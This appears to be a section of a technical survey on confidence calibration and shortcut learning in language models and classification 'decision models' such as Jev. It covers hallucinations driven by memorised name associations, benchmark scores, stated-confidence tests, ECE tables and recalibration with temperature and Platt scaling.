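A model can also learn a shortcut during pre-training, before it is given a task. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) reports that the language models tested tended to label a hypothesis as entailed when it matched a statement they had memorised, even if the premise did not support it. Such a model might accept that "The shop closed early" entails "Paris is the capital of France". A classifier trained on hypotheses alone makes a similar mistake, but here the cue comes from the pre-training text, so balancing the labels in an inference dataset would not remove it.

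Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied how such associations produce hallucinations. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small language models on texts about some of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise they drew the attribute at random from all $K$ possible values. For a person who was not in the training data, the value linked to the surname is therefore correct with probability

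$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible cities (an invented number), the city linked to a surname has a 90.1% chance of being correct for a new person with that surname. A model that has learned the pattern perfectly gives that city 90.1% confidence every time. Its confidence is well calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold can separate them. The BERT classifier that uses only word overlap has the same problem.

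All the tested methods of detecting hallucinations got worse as $\rho$ rose, including those that use the model's internal vectors. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but the models did so less often as the link with surnames grew stronger. Models with a billion parameters were no better at this than smaller ones.

The team then put factual questions to four large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names occurred together more often, the models stated higher confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently. For two open models whose internal values the team could read, the detectors were barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence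 from the invented people, because names also occur together when the answer is true. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model, so the size of the effect may differ in the latest chat models.

### Decision models on difficult pairs

The broadest evidence on decision models comes from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). They tested Jev on 37 datasets and gave identical requests to Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. Jev scored higher on 27.

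Jev's accuracy on the three rounds of the ANLI inference test was 81.4%, 74.0% and 67.7%. The BERT classifier that Hossain and colleagues tested scored 31.1% on ANLI, but ANLI's writers kept pairs that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa, so the test is biased against those encoders. Jev also scored 85.0% on PAWS, where the two sentences in each pair share most of their words. These pairs came from Wikipedia, so the result is not directly comparable with the low scores of classifiers trained on Quora questions.

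The test also included messages that fit none of the 150 intended categories, with a "none of these" option for them. Jev chose this option for 77.6% of such messages, and was right 94.1% of the times it chose it. The option therefore helps a good deal, but Jev still wrongly put more than a fifth of these messages in one of the 150 categories.

These scores suggest that Jev relies less on crude word overlap than older encoders do, but they cannot show what it relies on instead. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, reports that Jev's architecture and training data are secret, so outsiders cannot check the data for test examples or misleading cues. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) cites other studies in which Jev's answers changed when the options were renamed and were inconsistent across logically linked questions.

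Some challenge data exist for decision models. Delaunay's results on HANS are encouraging because the larger decision models stayed fairly well calibrated. A test like Matton and colleagues', which pairs the same solution with different user opinions, would also be useful. It would not require access to Jev's training data, but the 37 datasets do not include one.

### Confidence in words

Many commercial chat services do not reveal token probabilities, so users often prompt the model to state its confidence in its reply. This stated confidence is generated text and is not guaranteed to match the model's internal probabilities.

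ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 chat models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books. Another group asked for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave an answer and a probability, which the team scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% scores

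$$0.25 \times (1-0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times (0-0.25)^2 = 0.1875$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it understates how well the volunteer judged their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and always stating 82.7% confidence would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, and always stating 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. All these models have newer versions, and one volunteer is a very small sample.

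Preference training may be one reason chat models' confidence is poorly calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7% to 7.4% during post-training. It also cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% for wrong answers.

Scores from *Confidence Bench* cannot be compared directly with the encoders' scores, because the encoders did not answer the same questions. The emotion study does not allow this comparison either, because GPT-6 Luna was asked only for a label.

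### Measured calibration of decision models

The emotion study did measure the probabilities of its decision models and encoders on the same texts. It also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the label names. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling.

| System | ECE as returned | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
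| Jev | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label probabilities | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 22.6 | 5.9 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | 19.5 | 5.9 |

Without any adjustment, the decision models' probabilities were better calibrated than the encoders', particularly those of encoders fine-tuned on another dataset. But Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest ECE, so special training for decisions was not necessary to reach this level. The encoders' training may have added to their overconfidence, because it could run for up to 20 passes over the data and the team kept the version with the best F1, which doesn't measure confidence.

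The last column is optimistic because Piccolo and colleagues fitted each temperature on half of the test set and measured the ECE on the other half. For an encoder fine-tuned on a different dataset, this requires labelled texts from the new dataset, which its user may not have. When they instead fitted the temperature on the test set of the encoder's own training dataset, the ECE on new datasets was 12.0% for tabularisai and 10.1% for XLM-EMO, both still higher than for the uncorrected decision models.

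Fitting temperatures on the new data removes most of the difference. On familiar data, the study found no clear difference in ECE between the corrected encoders and the decision models. A firm with enough labels to fine-tune an encoder can therefore also correct the encoder's confidence, and would lose little by choosing it over a decision model.

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models on search results, using human assessors' judgments of whether each passage answered a query. When Jev gave a passage more than a 90% chance of being relevant, the assessors agreed only 66% of the time. None of the other models tested was well calibrated either, including three older ranking models, two of which were fine-tuned encoders.

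The team corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers:

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. With two options, temperature scaling is the special case where $b$ is zero and $a$ is $1/T$. The extra number $b$ can correct a model that labels passages relevant too often.

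Zhuang and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ on 2,257 judged pairs from 2019, and much of the improvement held for queries from 2021 and a new collection of passages. After correction, Jev had a better Brier score than the three older ranking models, mainly because it more clearly separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. An open decision model from Perplexity scored about the same, at 0.144 to Jev's 0.147.

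Results on other tasks are mixed. Deußer and colleagues conclude that Jev's probabilities are well calibrated when it chooses from a list. However, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that, with 77 possible labels, answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, and answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. Jev rounds its figures to two decimals, so a confidence of 1.0 should mean an error rate of at most about 0.5%, but the actual rate was 2.5%.

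The confidence field in Jev's answers can also mislead a reader who takes it for a probability. For $K$ options, Jev's documentation defines it as

$$\frac{K\,p_{\max} - 1}{K-1}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen option. With two options, a probability of 90% becomes a confidence of 80%. With 77 options the two figures are almost the same.

Many users of yes-or-no questions flag a text whenever its probability reaches 50%, which can be a poor threshold even for a model that ranks texts well. On a small set of prompt injections, Jev ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but missed half of the attacks at this threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha and Husain, 2026) compared six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant. Only three models, not including Jev, had any threshold at which they caught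 at least 80% of the faulty logs and at least 80% of the logs they flagged were faulty.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no vendor can promise calibrated probabilities for every customer. Jev gives two companies the same probability for the same message and question, even if such messages are more often spam at one of them. The argument holds when the same text should have different probabilities at the two companies. If the companies merely receive different mixes of texts, a model that gave the exact probability for each text would be calibrated for both, but nobody has shown that Jev or any other model does this. Molas recommends that customers treat Jev's figures as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. In Islam's test, a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third.
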